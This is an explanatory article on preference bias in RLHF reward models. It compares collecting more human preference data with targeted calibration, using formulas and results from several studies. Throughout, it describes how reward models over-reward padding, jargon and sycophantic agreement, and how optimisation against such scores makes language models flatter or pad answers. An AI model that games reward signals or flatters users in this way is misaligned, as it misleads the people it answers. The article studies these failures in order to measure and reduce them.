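# Debiasing reward models: human preference data versus calibration methods

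## Reward models, preference bias and two ways to reduce it

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score meant to predict human preference. Chatbot developers use reward models because people cannot grade every answer a language model produces during training. People compare a limited number of answers, the reward model learns to predict those comparisons, and its scores then replace human judgement. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

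Reward models also learn unintended biases. Many give higher scores for length, bulleted lists, technical vocabulary or agreement with the user than the value of these features to a reader justifies. Developers can collect more or better human comparisons, or they can identify a specific bias and correct for it directly. Whether the first method works as well as the second depends partly on how one defines an unbiased reward model, and there is more than one reasonable definition.

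### How preference pairs become scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. In human preference data, people supply the labels. AI models can also supply them, at lower cost. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes both sources and several ways to combine them. Here, "mixed" datasets are those that combine the two.

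The number of pairs in a preference dataset can overstate how much information it holds. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, so they hold much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. They then need a rule that links two such numbers to a human choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, as

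$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 give exactly the same prediction. Only the gap counts, and a single score means nothing on its own.

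Training then lowers the average of the following loss over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if people did choose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the other.

This loss doesn't depend on why people chose one answer over the other. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the pairs in a dataset. A reward model that learned only to score the longer answer 0.41 points higher would reduce the average loss from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.673. That gain is small, but it requires no understanding of the answers. The longer answers may have won because they were more thorough or because padding impressed the labellers, and the labels would be the same in both cases.

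### What the scores are for

Developers use reward models to select training data, to train a policy and to choose among finished answers. The policy is the language model that the scores act on. The simplest use is best-of-N: draw N answers from the policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score,

$$y^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

The policy does not change, but a slight bias in the reward model can still matter a lot. If sixteen answers are about equally good, a small bonus for length is enough to determine which one the user sees.

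Reinforcement learning changes the policy. Left alone, it would chase high scores into strange territory, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as the new policy gives answers that the old one rarely gave. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, so a larger $\beta$ means a harder push towards high reward. (Lambert, like many papers, multiplies the penalty by β instead, which makes his β the inverse of this one.)

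This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

with $Z(x)$ there to make the probabilities add up to one. Take two equally good answers that the starting policy gives equally often, and let one of them earn an extra point merely for being a bulleted list. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy picks the list over the other answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 5$ it does so 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the direction is clear enough: a moderate bias in the scores can become a near-universal habit in the policy.

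### Three standards for an unbiased reward model

A bias feature is a property of an answer, such as length, that a reward model may reward beyond its worth, and preference bias is that excess. The difficulty is in "worth". At least three standards are in use, and a reward model can meet one while failing another:

- **Pairwise agreement:** in each pair, the reward model prefers the answer that people prefer.
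- **Matched rate:** over many pairs, the reward model favours the feature as often as people do.
- **Indifference:** when two answers are equally correct, the feature has no effect on the score.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for pairwise agreement and matched rate. It uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature. A language model rewrites an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrites the result to remove the feature. Both versions have been rewritten, so the side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel.

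For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people prefer the version with more of the feature, and 0 if they do not. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i > 0), \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i > 0) - h_i\,\big|$$

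Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature. The human skew is the average of the $h_i$, and Bharadwaj and colleagues use it as the target rather than 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. It was about 40% across the five features they studied.

A reward model's skew can match people's even when miscalibration is high. Suppose that in pairs 1 to 5 the reward model prefers the longer answer and people prefer the shorter one, and that in pairs 6 to 10 these preferences are reversed. Both choose the longer answer five times out of ten, so both skews are 50% and the match is perfect. But miscalibration is 100%, because they disagree on every pair.

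A disagreement is an over-reward if the reward model chose the longer answer against the majority, and an under-reward if it chose the shorter one. Miscalibration is the sum of the two counts, and the gap between the reward model's skew and the human skew is the difference between them. The gap therefore cannot exceed the miscalibration, and zero miscalibration guarantees a matched rate, but a matched rate guarantees very little about single pairs. A blanket length penalty can also close the gap in an unhelpful way, because it removes some over-rewards but may create under-rewards in pairs where the longer answer was better.

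Pairwise agreement also has a weakness, because people disagree with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and dropped the pairs that ended in a tie or a full split, which left 85 to 98. Their agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. For length the rate is 71.9%, or 14 unanimous votes in 89 pairs. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous on about 22, or somewhat fewer if they could also vote for a tie, as the judges could. On vagueness, where the judges were the paper's own authors, 56 of 98 votes were unanimous. The majority label for length on any single pair therefore depends heavily on chance, and probably no reward model can reach zero miscalibration. The overall human rate is a steadier target, because chance partly averages out across pairs.

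Indifference is a different kind of standard because it does not depend on people's taste. The closest existing test is probably the Ties subset of the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), whose prompts have many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. It may score "red" above "green", but only slightly.

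Indifference can conflict with the human standards. Suppose people prefer the bulleted version of a recipe in eight pairs out of ten, with the content unchanged. A reward model whose scores don't depend on formatting meets the standard of indifference but doesn't reflect a real preference. Overcorrection means removing a real quality signal or reversing the bias. Whether the model is overcorrected or successfully debiased depends on whether a tidy layout is part of what makes a recipe good, which it plausibly is. Flattery is a harder case, because people may enjoy it and still be worse off for it.

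### What RewardBench measures

Most work on debiasing also reports a general quality score, usually from RewardBench. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* from prompts that each come with a verified better answer and a worse one. A reward model's score is its accuracy, the share of prompts on which it rates the better answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. The main sections cover chat, hard chat (with answers that look polished but respond to a different question), safety and reasoning. The team built it partly because disagreement among annotators capped accuracy at 60 to 70% on older test sets, which were drawn from ordinary human comparisons.

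RewardBench 2 is harder than the original, and Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on it. Except in the Ties subset, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Both versions are still in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on each but leaves out the Ties subset, the only part that comes close to testing indifference.

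A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling better than in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. In reinforcement learning runs with 17 reward models, very low scores were associated with weaker policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among top models between benchmark score and the results of RLHF.

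RewardBench accuracy also doesn't measure bias. The better and worse answers in a pair can differ in many ways at once, and a reward model that strongly favors length will be marked correct whenever the better answer is longer. If a debiasing method leaves the RewardBench score unchanged, that is decent evidence that the reward model can still distinguish good answers from bad ones, but it doesn't show whether the method reduced the bias.

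### Three meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" causes a fair amount of confusion in this literature, because it has three uses.

In forecasting, a model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For a reward model, this means that when it gives answers a 73% chance of being preferred, people should prefer them about 73% of the time. A calibrated reward model can still rank answers differently from people. If it gives the higher-ranked answer a 60% chance in every pair, and people prefer that answer 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but disagrees with people on 40% of pairs. A reward model can also rank the answer people prefer first in every pair and still be poorly calibrated, for example if it never gives that answer more than a 55% chance.

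Bharadwaj and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement with human majorities, and "miscalibration" here always means a lack of that agreement. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use "calibration" to mean correcting scores. They treat each score as a true reward plus a term that depends only on the bias feature, then estimate that term and subtract it. Checking whether the corrected scores agree better with people, or give more accurate probabilities, is a separate step.

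### The two approaches

The first approach relies on human preference data. If a reward model overvalues length because its training pairs were too few, too carelessly labeled or too narrow, then more or better pairs should teach it when length matters. Nobody has to list the biases in advance, which helps because no complete list exists. However, people have biases of their own, and more labels may pass these biases on to the model. Lambert reports that academic work finds AI labels about as good as human ones, while leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

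The second approach is targeted calibration, which covers any procedure that reduces a reward model's reliance on a named bias feature. The procedure may adjust scores after training (post-hoc reward calibration, as Huang and colleagues do), add a penalty during training, or change the reward model's internal activations.

This section counts constructed training pairs as targeted calibration, even though they are training data, because researchers decide beforehand which feature to penalize rather than collecting more votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, have a language model fill a rejected answer with jargon, then train the reward model to prefer the originally chosen answer to this new version, without any person comparing the two.

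The two remedies overlap somewhat. In those constructed pairs, the choice of the better original answer still comes from the existing dataset, and ordinary training sets can also contain constructed pairs. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on the Skywork collection, which includes both HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, and OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter known biases. Those models had therefore already been trained on data of both kinds when their skew was measured.

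No published experiment appears to compare the two remedies on the same reward model with equal budgets. The evidence comes from separate studies, which differ in the biases they target, the data they use and how they define "unbiased".

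## Where reward models depart from people on five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on five features that language models tend to overuse. Length means added words without added substance, and structure means lists in place of prose. Jargon is technical vocabulary that the question doesn't call for. Sycophancy is agreement with the user's stated view, and vagueness is many broad claims where a few specific ones would tell the reader more. One sample question is about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, the jargon version calls this "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic version opens by praising the user for asking.

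The researchers chose these five features in advance, and the list is certainly incomplete, so their test can show that a reward model is biased but not that it is unbiased. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that needs only a reward model's inputs and outputs. The search found stranger biases in a newer reward model from Skywork, the company that assembled the training data for the models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. That newer model had the top score on RewardBench 2, yet it often gave higher scores to answers with redundant spaces between words and to answers with invented content.

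### Building pairs that differ in one feature

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short answers is a misleading test for length bias. If the long answers in the sample also happen to be more careful, the comparison attributes the effect of care to length. The reward model could then appear to strongly favor long answers even if length had no effect on its scores.

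A better test changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest alone. Language models can do the rewriting, but they change other things along the way. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typing errors even when the instruction is to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice. Let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that adds the feature and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ a rewrite that removes it. For an answer that starts without the feature, the two possible comparisons are

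$$\text{one rewrite: } r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(y), \qquad \text{two rewrites: } r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$$

In the second comparison, the rewriter has corrected the typing errors in both answers, so the difference in score no longer includes the effect of that correction.

Reber and colleagues checked this by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. They put typing errors into the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to start with a consonant. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Its rewrite scored −5.6, and so did a rewrite of that rewrite, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate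 stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimates from the other two methods moved away from zero.

When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several reward models that did well on RewardBench, they found a much smaller effect of length than the comparison of averages had shown. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting with GPT-4o, so the length preference they found is harder to dismiss as such an artefact.

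Double rewriting works only if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. That seems reasonable for typing errors and less so for vagueness. The instruction for the vague version is to give an overview that touches on many aspects, which encourages a list. In the paper's printed example, the vague version is a bulleted list and the specific version is running prose. Some of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for bullets. The instruction printed in the appendix for removing structure is also, word for word, the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, since the large preference for the structured versions suggests that the two versions did differ in structure.

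For the length pairs, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were padding by design. Votes on these pairs show how people judge padding, but they are little evidence of how people judge an answer that is longer because it covers more.

### Who judged the pairs

Each feature had 100 pairs. For length, structure and jargon, the questions were single English sentences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. Testing sycophancy requires questions that express the user's opinion, so the researchers generated 100 of them, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. People wrote 78 of them, and the researchers generated the other 22.

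Three people judged each pair of answers. They could choose either answer or a tie, and had to give a reason. For four of the features, they were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, who had passed its assessment for AI tasks. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so the authors judged those pairs themselves, following the same instructions. But they had set out to study vagueness as a defect, and had picked scientific questions because a preference for vague answers there would be a clear flaw. The vagueness result therefore compares reward models with three researchers who already had a view on vagueness.

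The agreement rates range from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness, and they can't fall below 66.7%. Three people choosing by coin toss would average 75%, which is higher than the rates for length and sycophancy.

The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork collection. They were strong models by the usual measure, RewardBench. Skywork reported that the largest led its leaderboard in October 2024, with a score of 94.3. Because the four models share a training set, their results are better evidence about that dataset than about reward models in general.

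Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models asked directly which of two answers is better. GPT-4o had written all the answers it judged.

### What the reward models preferred

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The features differ too much for this average to be very informative.

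| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration | Unanimous human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | 40 of 95 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26–44% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 29 of 91 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | 56 of 98 |
| Sycophancy | below people's | above the models' | 40.6% | 19 of 85 |

The last column follows from the published agreement rates. The value for length is a range because miscalibration can't be smaller than the gap between the two skews, and it can be at most about 44% for length, given the 39.4% average and the values for the other four features.

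Structure is the feature on which reward models have perhaps the worst reputation, and here they matched people almost exactly. Both chose the list about nine times in ten. Low miscalibration comes cheaply in such a case, though. If a reward model's choices had nothing to do with people's on individual pairs, the expected share of disagreements would be

$$m(1-h) + h(1-m)$$

where $m$ is the reward model's skew and $h$ the human skew. With both at 89.5%, that is 19%. The observed 12.6% is better, but a crude rule that always picks the list would do better still, at about 10.5%.

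Jargon is the opposite case. The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The models' rate is close to neutral and might pass if the standard were indifference. But unrelated choices made at these two rates would disagree on 49% of pairs, and the models disagreed with people on more than half. Their scores on these pairs therefore carried no visible information about which version people would prefer. Always choosing the plain version would have reduced the disagreement to 20.9%.

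If the reward models' choices on length were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on 53% of pairs. They disagreed less often than that, so the models did learn something about when people accept a longer answer, but they still favored length by 26 points more than people did. With only 89 usable pairs, the margin of error on the human skew is about ten points either way for length and about eight for jargon. Both gaps between models and people are too wide for sampling error to explain. Small differences between features could be sampling error, so it would be unwise to rank the features by miscalibration beyond the broad split between structure and the rest.

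The LLM judges also tended to prefer the rewritten versions and differed from the human majority, so the problem isn't limited to models that output a score. It also matters for any study that uses an LLM judge instead of people to decide whether debiasing has worked.

### Why sycophancy looks calibrated and isn't

The reward models chose the sycophantic version less often than people did, though the gap was probably modest. Over the five features, the gap between reward-model and human skew averaged 20.5 points, or about 102 in total. Length and jargon account for 26 or 27 points each, and structure for almost none. That leaves about 50 for vagueness and sycophancy together, most of which seems to come from vagueness. Judged by skew alone, these reward models look slightly strict about sycophancy and don't appear to need correction for it.

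Yet the reward models disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. The two findings are compatible because over-rewards and under-rewards cancel in the skew. For example, if the skew were ten points, the models would have chosen the sycophantic version against the majority on about 15% of pairs and rejected it against the majority on about 25%, for a difference of 10 points and a total of 40%.

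Errors of this kind could arise if people accept agreement in some conversations and not in others. Someone who asks whether modern art is lazy may be more content with an answer that starts by agreeing than someone with a factual misconception would be. A reward model will miss this distinction if it treats all agreement alike or responds to some unrelated difference between the two versions. Because the rewriting instruction ruled out exaggeration, the versions often differed only slightly in flattery.

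The disagreement on sycophancy may also come from noise in the human labels. Only 19 of the 85 three-person votes on sycophancy were unanimous, and coin tosses would have produced about 21. If the majority label is mostly luck, any reward model will disagree with it nearly half the time. Three votes per pair are too few to tell whether a reward model misjudged flattery or three other people would have reversed the label. Collecting more votes on the same 100 pairs would help more than using a larger set of pairs with three votes each.

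In either case, a uniform penalty on agreement is the wrong correction, because reward models already favor agreement less than people do and the penalty would widen that gap. The retraining experiment in the same paper slightly increased miscalibration on sycophancy.

### Do reward models amplify small leans in the data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. They labeled which answers had each feature, using GPT-4o for structure, jargon and vagueness. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%.

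They also computed correlations between a response having a feature and being chosen. On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for those of a strong reward model. For length, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67. They infer from this that reward models may turn subtle artefacts in the data into much stronger preferences.

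The human average correlation of −0.12 combines a strong liking for lists with a strong dislike of jargon, so it doesn't mean that people mildly dislike every feature. In pairs where one answer has a feature and the other lacks it, the correlation between having it and winning would be twice the skew minus one. For length, that gives −0.33 for people and +0.20 for the four reward models together. The published correlations have the same signs but very different sizes, so they must reflect something other than the skews, perhaps the amount of extra length or the choices of a single reward model. They show that people's and reward models' preferences differ in direction, but not how much the reward models exaggerate.

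Skew somewhat exaggerates a reward model's bias because it records which answer scored higher and ignores the margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a score advantage of only 0.18. If a reward model learned exactly this advantage and nothing else distinguished the two answers, it would score the jargon version higher in every counterfactual pair. Its skew would be 100%, even though its predicted win rate matched the training data exactly. Such a small advantage can still affect which answers are selected, since best-of-N also keeps whichever answer scores highest.

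The actual results fit the idea of amplification unevenly:

- **Jargon:** the reward models chose it in 47.5% of counterfactual pairs, which is less often than the training labels did. The large gap is between the training labels and the people on Prolific.
- **Structure:** the preference did grow, from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5%. But people's preference was just as strong once the feature stood alone, so the reward models may have recovered a real taste that other differences between answers had partly hidden.
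- **Length:** the correlation in the training sample was close to the one in the human votes, which was slightly negative. The reward model's was strongly positive. Amplification would make a negative correlation more negative, so a different mechanism must be at work.

That mechanism remains unclear. People may prefer longer responses in some kinds of conversation and shorter ones in others, with the reward model learning only the first pattern. Length may also correlate with a feature that nobody labeled. Or the preference may come from the language model the developers started with, before any training on preference pairs. The LLM judges offer weak evidence for this last explanation, since they shared the preference and there is no sign that the Skywork pairs influenced them.

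The jargon figure is also uncertain because it depends only on the pairs in which one answer had jargon and the other didn't. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs were like this, the margin of error would be about four points either way, almost enough to include an even split. To test amplification directly, researchers could train the same reward model separately on versions of the data that favour a feature to different degrees, then measure how the model's preference for that feature changes.

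### Whose choices the Skywork labels record

Bharadwaj and colleagues call the winning answers in the training data "human-chosen", which is inaccurate for most of the collection. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 pairs from seven datasets, with the source of the labels for each. All four reward models were trained on version 0.2, which omits 4,957 pairs from one of the four Magpie datasets because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench's test prompts. That leaves 77,016 pairs.

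| Component | Pairs in v0.2 | Share | Source of the preference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 54,582 | 70.9% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 11.0% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9.4% | people |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.7% | a rule, applied to labels checked by GPT-4 |

In the Magpie datasets, a language model wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion, and suspected its ratings were biased. They lowered some of the scores by hand before selecting pairs, which changed the mix of pairs but not the labels. About half of the selected Magpie pairs are maths problems, where a numbered solution is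 often clearer, and this may explain part of the 65.5%.

WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless requests with answers that either comply or refuse. Liu and colleagues list its annotators as human, which would raise the human share of their collection to 18%. But they used its training set, and *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models wrote the matched refusals and compliant answers in that set, GPT-4 labelled them, and people checked a sample of 500. Only the separate test set is labelled entirely by people, and even those labels record whether a request is harmful and whether an answer refuses it, not which of two answers is better. Liu and colleagues derived the preferences from a rule that favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly.

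OffsetBias also complicates the diagnosis, because it was built to reduce bias. According to *OffsetBias* (2024), GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers and various other models wrote the chosen ones, so that GPT-4's habits, including long answers, would appear more often in the rejected answers. The reward models still preferred padded answers in 60% of pairs, even though OffsetBias made up a ninth of their training data. The preference might have been stronger without it, but nobody has published that comparison for these models.

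In the remaining dataset, HelpSteer2, people rated each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities, and the answer rated more helpful became the chosen one. HelpSteer2 supplies fewer than one in ten pairs, so comparing the training data with human votes mainly compares ArmoRM's preferences with those of people on Prolific. The reward model's labels slightly favoured jargon, people disliked it, and the new reward models ended up between the two. These results don't show whether labels from people would have passed on the same biases.

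Researchers could partly answer that question with the same collection. If the 2,500 pairs were drawn at random, only about 230 came from HelpSteer2. Repeating the count on all 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs would show whether human raters' choices lean towards lists and jargon, as those in the whole collection do. Training a reward model on those pairs alone would show whether it learns the same preference.

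## What more human preference data changes

A reward model starts out as a language model, and it may favour some answers before it is trained on any preference pairs. The preference for padded answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured could have come from that language model. If so, preference data might help by overwriting all the inherited biases at once, including those nobody has identified. How well this works depends on how much data it takes and whether the biases are ever fully overwritten.

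### Values inherited from the language model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for inherited biases by asking questions that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary (each a word or a fragment of one) as a reply. Sorting the scores ranks all possible one-token answers, so the result doesn't depend on which answers the researchers thought of. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had used this method on two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

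Christian and colleagues tested whether this went beyond one question, using word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "friends" and "love". Ten leading reward models scored only these words on 54 wordings of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the two families don't simply prefer certain common words regardless of the question. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency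 words for Llama-based models.

The language models underneath lean the same way. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to these words, both before and after instruction training. They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Solving the earlier formula for the optimal policy for its reward term shows which reward would turn Gemma into Llama:

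$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Christian and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that at least one of the models is likely to produce, because very rare tokens would otherwise dominate the result. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came last, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

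### How many pairs it takes to overwrite them

Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and kept every training setting the same. One run for each model used the Skywork collection, which has about 77,000 pairs. The other runs used subsets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

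In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed quickly until about a third of the way through training, and then stayed about the same until the end. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". Training went through the data twice, so the narrowing stopped after roughly 51,000 pairs, before the models had seen the whole collection once.

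With Unified Feedback, larger datasets left a smaller gap at the end of training, and Christian and colleagues conclude that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more. This estimate depends heavily on the runs with 106,000 pairs, the largest size they tried. Larger subsets also meant more training steps, since every run went through its data twice. Extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the improvement, though, because the later steps in the Skywork run changed so little.

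The estimate doesn't carry over to Qwen, Alibaba's model family. A reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other two didn't shrink during the Skywork run and remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. A large gap also remained between Gemma-based and Llama-based versions of another group's reward model, the GRM, after more than 630,000 pairs. GRM training includes a penalty that preserves the language model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this penalty may also preserve the model's values, but they didn't test this.

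People labelled fewer than one in ten of the Skywork pairs, and Christian and colleagues give no breakdown for Unified Feedback, so the 100,000 pairs should not all be counted as human judgements. Labels from people alone might overwrite inherited values faster or slower than these pairs did.

Two reward models can also agree and still disagree with people. Christian and colleagues didn't ask people to rank the same words, so there is no human rate for agency or communion to compare the models with. If both models move towards the preferences of whichever AI model labelled most of the pairs, the gap between them closes, but they share a new bias.

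There is some evidence that reward models can learn to prefer longer answers even when the labels don't favour them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, after swapping a random share of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, though Wu writes the two correlations with different symbols, so they may not be strictly comparable. Swapping half of the labels makes them random, so they favour neither long nor short answers. The preference for length must therefore come from the starting model or the training procedure, and the original human labels seem to have reduced it.

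### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *WorldPM*, using votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They formed about 15 million pairs of answers, treated the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs. All the labels come from people, but voters don't compare two answers side by side, and earlier answers have more time to collect votes.

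The effect of more data depended on the test and the size of the model. On test sets with answers that look good but include a planted error or miss the question, the loss kept falling as the data grew for all three model sizes. One of these test sets, OffsetBias, targets known weaknesses of reward models, so this is good evidence that human data can reduce biases that nobody named during training. On questions with a checkable answer, such as maths and code, the largest model improved steadily, the middle one improved only on some tests, and the smallest improved on none.

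More data didn't improve results on tests of preference itself, and on some of them the loss rose. This was true for votes from Chatbot Arena, expert ratings from HelpSteer2 and a set labelled by GPT-4. The result is a problem for the case for human data, which should help most with agreement with people. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is style, because their reward models relied on it less and less while many voters and AI judges still rewarded it. Correcting for style put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more data still didn't improve the results, which they leave as an open question.

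Wang and colleagues' analysis of style also shows that reward models can amplify a human preference in their training data. For forum pairs held back from training, Wang and colleagues recorded which answer was longer, which one the voters preferred and which one the reward model preferred. The voters tended to prefer the longer answer, and the reward models preferred it more often than the voters did. This excess shrank with more human preference data and larger models but never disappeared.

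Most of the progress came from pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer won, but on only 57% of the pairs where the shorter one did. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, the reward model's skew at that point was

$$0.82\,p + 0.43\,(1-p)$$

The reward model picks the longer answer more often than voters did, unless voters preferred it more than about 70% of the time. As training went on, the model's accuracy on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer hardly moved from 82%. Its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter answer rose logarithmically to 57%, so each doubling of the data added the same gain. Going from 7.5 million pairs to 15 million therefore helps about as much as going from 500,000 to 1 million, which makes human data an expensive way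 to reduce length bias.

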